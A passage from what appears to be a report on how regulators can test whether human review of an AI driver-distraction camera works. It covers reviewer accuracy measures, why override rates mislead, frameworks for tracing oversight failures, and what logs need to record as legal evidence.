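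Here *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who guesses has a *d′* of 0, whatever proportion of flags she rejects. A *d′* of 1.40 means she can tell the two kinds apart but makes many mistakes.

If the reviewer removes 70% of the false flags, the score of the never-distracted driver in the earlier example rises from 60 to 88, and the score of a driver who is distracted 1% of the time rises from 42 to about 74. But the careful driver in tinted glasses, who starts with 80 false flags, ends up with a score of 76, almost the same as the distracted driver. This assumes that the reviewer judges clips of drivers in tinted glasses equally well, and she may well be worse at it. An authority should therefore look at the results for each group as well as the average.

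Whether 55% is good enough depends on what the haulier does with the flags. It might be enough for choosing who gets a refresher course, but it seems far too low for dismissals, because 41 of the 91 upheld flags are still wrong.

The authority could then repeat the test with new clips, allowing only 12 seconds for each, as in the reviewer's normal work. Suppose she now rejects 58 of the 138 wrong flags and 25 of the 62 right ones. Of the 117 flags she upholds, 37 are right, or 32%, compared with 31% of all the flags, so her review has achieved almost nothing. Her better result with two minutes per clip suggests that the problem lies with the haulier, which gives her too little time. If she had done equally badly with two minutes, the authority would have more reason to examine the vendor's interface and instructions, or her training.

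One test of one person leaves a wide margin of error. With 138 wrong flags, a result of 70% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 62% to 77%. The rate for right flags is less certain, at about 11% to 31%, because there are only 62. To judge the product rather than this reviewer, the authority would need results from many reviewers at different hauliers.

The authority also needs clips whose correct answers are known. For clear cases, it could record actors who check a mirror or hold a phone. For doubtful ones, two experts could judge each clip independently, and the authority could drop any clip on which they disagree. Dropping those clips would make the test easier than real work, which includes them. Some requirements have no answer key. *How to Test for Compliance* points out that fairness has several definitions, and an AI system cannot satisfy all of them at once. A test made up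 only of flagged clips also can't show whether anyone would notice the texting drivers that the camera misses.

### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

An authority may be tempted to skip the test and look up how often the reviewer rejects flags. In the first test she rejected 109 of 200, or 54.5%. The table shows how differently four reviewers could perform with exactly that rate:

| Reviewer | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Share of upheld flags that are right |
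|---|---|---|---|
| Makes as few mistakes as possible | 109 | 0 | 68% |
| The reviewer in the test | 97 | 12 | 55% |
| Rejects flags at random | 75 | 34 | 31% |
| Makes as many mistakes as possible | 47 | 62 | 0% |

The same problem affects low override rates. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS therefore asks whether the officers really exercise their own judgement. But officers can have the same agreement rate whether their overrides are right or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system is right 95% of the time and officers follow it in 95% of cases. If they overrule only its errors, every result is right, but if they overrule only correct recommendations, 90% are.

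An authority can still use the rejection rate to decide where to look. If a reviewer's rejection rate falls from 60% to 5% in the month after a new manager arrives, an inspector should find out whether the detector or the reviewer changed.

### Finding where oversight broke down

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a way to trace an oversight failure to its cause, which a test result alone does not show. It separates failures of monitoring, where the overseer lacks the right information, does not notice it or misinterprets it, from failures of intervention, where the overseer is unable to act or has no suitable action available at the time.

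The inspector can look for the cause of each of the 41 wrong flags that the reviewer upheld. If the clip ended before the driver's eyes reached the mirror, the reviewer lacked information, and the vendor should lengthen the clips. If the mirror was visible but she wrote "phone", she may have missed or misread it, and needs better training or a larger picture. If she wrote "mirror check" and upheld the flag anyway, she understood the clip, and the inspector should find out what happens to reviewers who reject too many flags.

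*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right goal, but an authority can rarely observe the reduction in harm directly, because it doesn't know which drivers would have lost their jobs without the reviewer. As a substitute, it can test the reviewer on cases where the correct answer is known.

The framework also includes a template in which an organisation documents who oversees what at three levels: individual outputs as they occur, the system's overall behaviour, and compliance with rules and contracts. Its designers intend auditors and regulators to use it too. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A haulier that appoints a reviewer and a safety manager could have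 the same gap, and neither person's log would show it. So far, only the template's designers have reported results, and a well-completed form could still describe oversight that doesn't work.

### Logs as evidence

An authority will usually ask for logs first, because they already exist and cover months of ordinary work. Their value as evidence depends on what the vendor decided to record.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a plain log of actions, times and permissions cannot show whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether someone had the authority and a usable period in which to intervene. A log that reads "flag created, score updated, bonus reduced" contains neither fact, and making it tamper-proof wouldn't add them. Janssen concludes that a record must identify events in legally relevant terms and show how they relate to each other.

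For the scoring tool, the log would need to record when the flag reached the reviewer, when she opened the clip, what her account allowed her to do then, and when the score went to payroll. If the clip reached her with 80 others at 11:55 on Friday and the score went to payroll at noon, she had no real chance to stop the score. An inspector could establish this from the log without interviewing anyone.

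Janssen claims only that such information is necessary. A complete log can still be false or document bad decisions. He has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach more correct findings with richer records, but has not reported results.

Even with a good log, an authority can prove more easily that oversight failed than that it worked. A reviewer who upholds a flag after four seconds cannot have watched a six-second clip to the end at normal speed. One who keeps the clip open for two minutes may have watched it carefully or done something else. The authority also can't check whether the reviewer's verdict was right unless someone still has the clip, and the vendor may have deleted it to protect the driver's privacy once the period for objections had passed. One compromise would be to keep a small sample of clips for longer, with the drivers' faces blurred in a way that leaves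 the direction of their gaze visible.

*How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where the checklist gives no clear result. At the haulage company, an inspector could start with the rota, the reviewer's permissions and the logs. Four seconds per clip or a broken reject button would be enough to show, without an experiment, that oversight does not work. If these checks found no problems, the inspector could ask the vendor for its own results on clips with known errors, since it is unclear whether the authority can make the haulage company's staff take a test.

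A vendor without such results has not necessarily broken the law, but it would have to show in some other way that people can oversee its product effectively. Good results also go out of date, and *How to Test for Compliance* leaves open how often organisations should repeat the tests, for example after software updates or changes of staff. A camera that receives monthly updates could need a new test before the haulier has finished acting on the last one.
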